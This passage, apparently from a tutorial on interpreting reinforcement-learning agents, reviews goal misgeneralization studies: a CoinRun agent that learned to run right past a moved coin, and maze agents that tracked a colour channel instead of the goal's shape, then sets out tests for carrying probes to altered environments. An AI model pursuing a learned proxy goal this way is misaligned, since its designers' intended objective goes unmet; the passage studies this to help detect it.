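Langosco and colleagues changed the game to separate the meanings. They compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images with and without a visible coin. The coin made no significant difference at any stage of a level, but being near the end raised the estimate a lot. They then made the wall at the end permeable, and the agent reached it 114 times and went through every time. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so it seemed that the actor had learned to move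 right and the critic had learned to value getting to the wall. An analyst who interpreted a feature from its effect on value would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about the agent's actions.

The network may respond weakly to the moved coin because the encoder no longer activates the hidden layer's coin feature, or because the feature is as active as before but has less effect on value. Langosco's group looked for coin features in the changed levels and found several that mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground, a result they called inconclusive. They had extracted new features from the changed levels instead of tracking the old coin direction. Their game also differed in other ways from the one Hilton's agent had trained on; for example, it lacked the squares that display the character's speed. Keeping the old direction fixed and measuring both its activation and its effect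 on value would have been more informative.

An agent may learn a more specific feature than researchers expect. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, which suggests that it had learned colour instead of shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports evidence for a third possibility, that agents find the goal through a single colour channel. Yellow on a screen consists of red and green light, and agents' choices between the gem and the red line correlated with their choices between a green line and a red one. An agent that seemed to prefer the line's shape had probably learned to find its goal through the red channel, where a red line is as visible as a yellow one.

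A few well-chosen training levels can prevent some of these confusions. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to run past it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In the maze, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a large region before the agent stopped relying on its location. Whether a feature's meaning is settled therefore depends on how often, if ever, the two candidate quantities differed during training, rather than on the total number of levels.

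### Before carrying an interpretation over

An analyst should list what else the feature could mean, then build situations in which its activation would differ depending on which meaning is correct. For a supposed coin feature, this means moving the coin, removing it, and moving the wall in separate tests. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban levels without an agent served this purpose because they separated a plan for the boxes from a forecast of what the agent would do.

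The next step is to apply the probe in the new environment without refitting it or changing its threshold, and to compare the result with a baseline from that environment. If the probe fails, a small set of labelled examples can show whether correcting a constant offset is enough or whether the probe needs new weights. The usual controls must be repeated for a refitted probe, because the quantity may be easier to decode from the raw observation or an untrained network in the new environment than in the old one. The refitted probe's accuracy would then reflect the change in environment rather than what the policy learned.

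Even when a probe transfers well, the policy may not use the quantity as it did before, so the analyst should repeat the intervention too. The edit may need a different strength, since activations can be larger or smaller in the new environment, as in the cart's wide corridor. The analyst should also test random edits of the same size there, because a policy may be easier to disturb in an unfamiliar environment.

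It also helps to vary one thing at a time and record where the interpretation stops working. In Li and colleagues' terms, this maps the region in which a local world model holds. Averaging Pi0's results over all seven alterations would hide the difference between new lighting, which it mostly tolerated, and a new starting position. Developers who keep training a policy need to repeat the tests in both original and altered scenes after each update, because Pi0's success in the original scenes stayed nearly constant while its performance in altered scenes collapsed.
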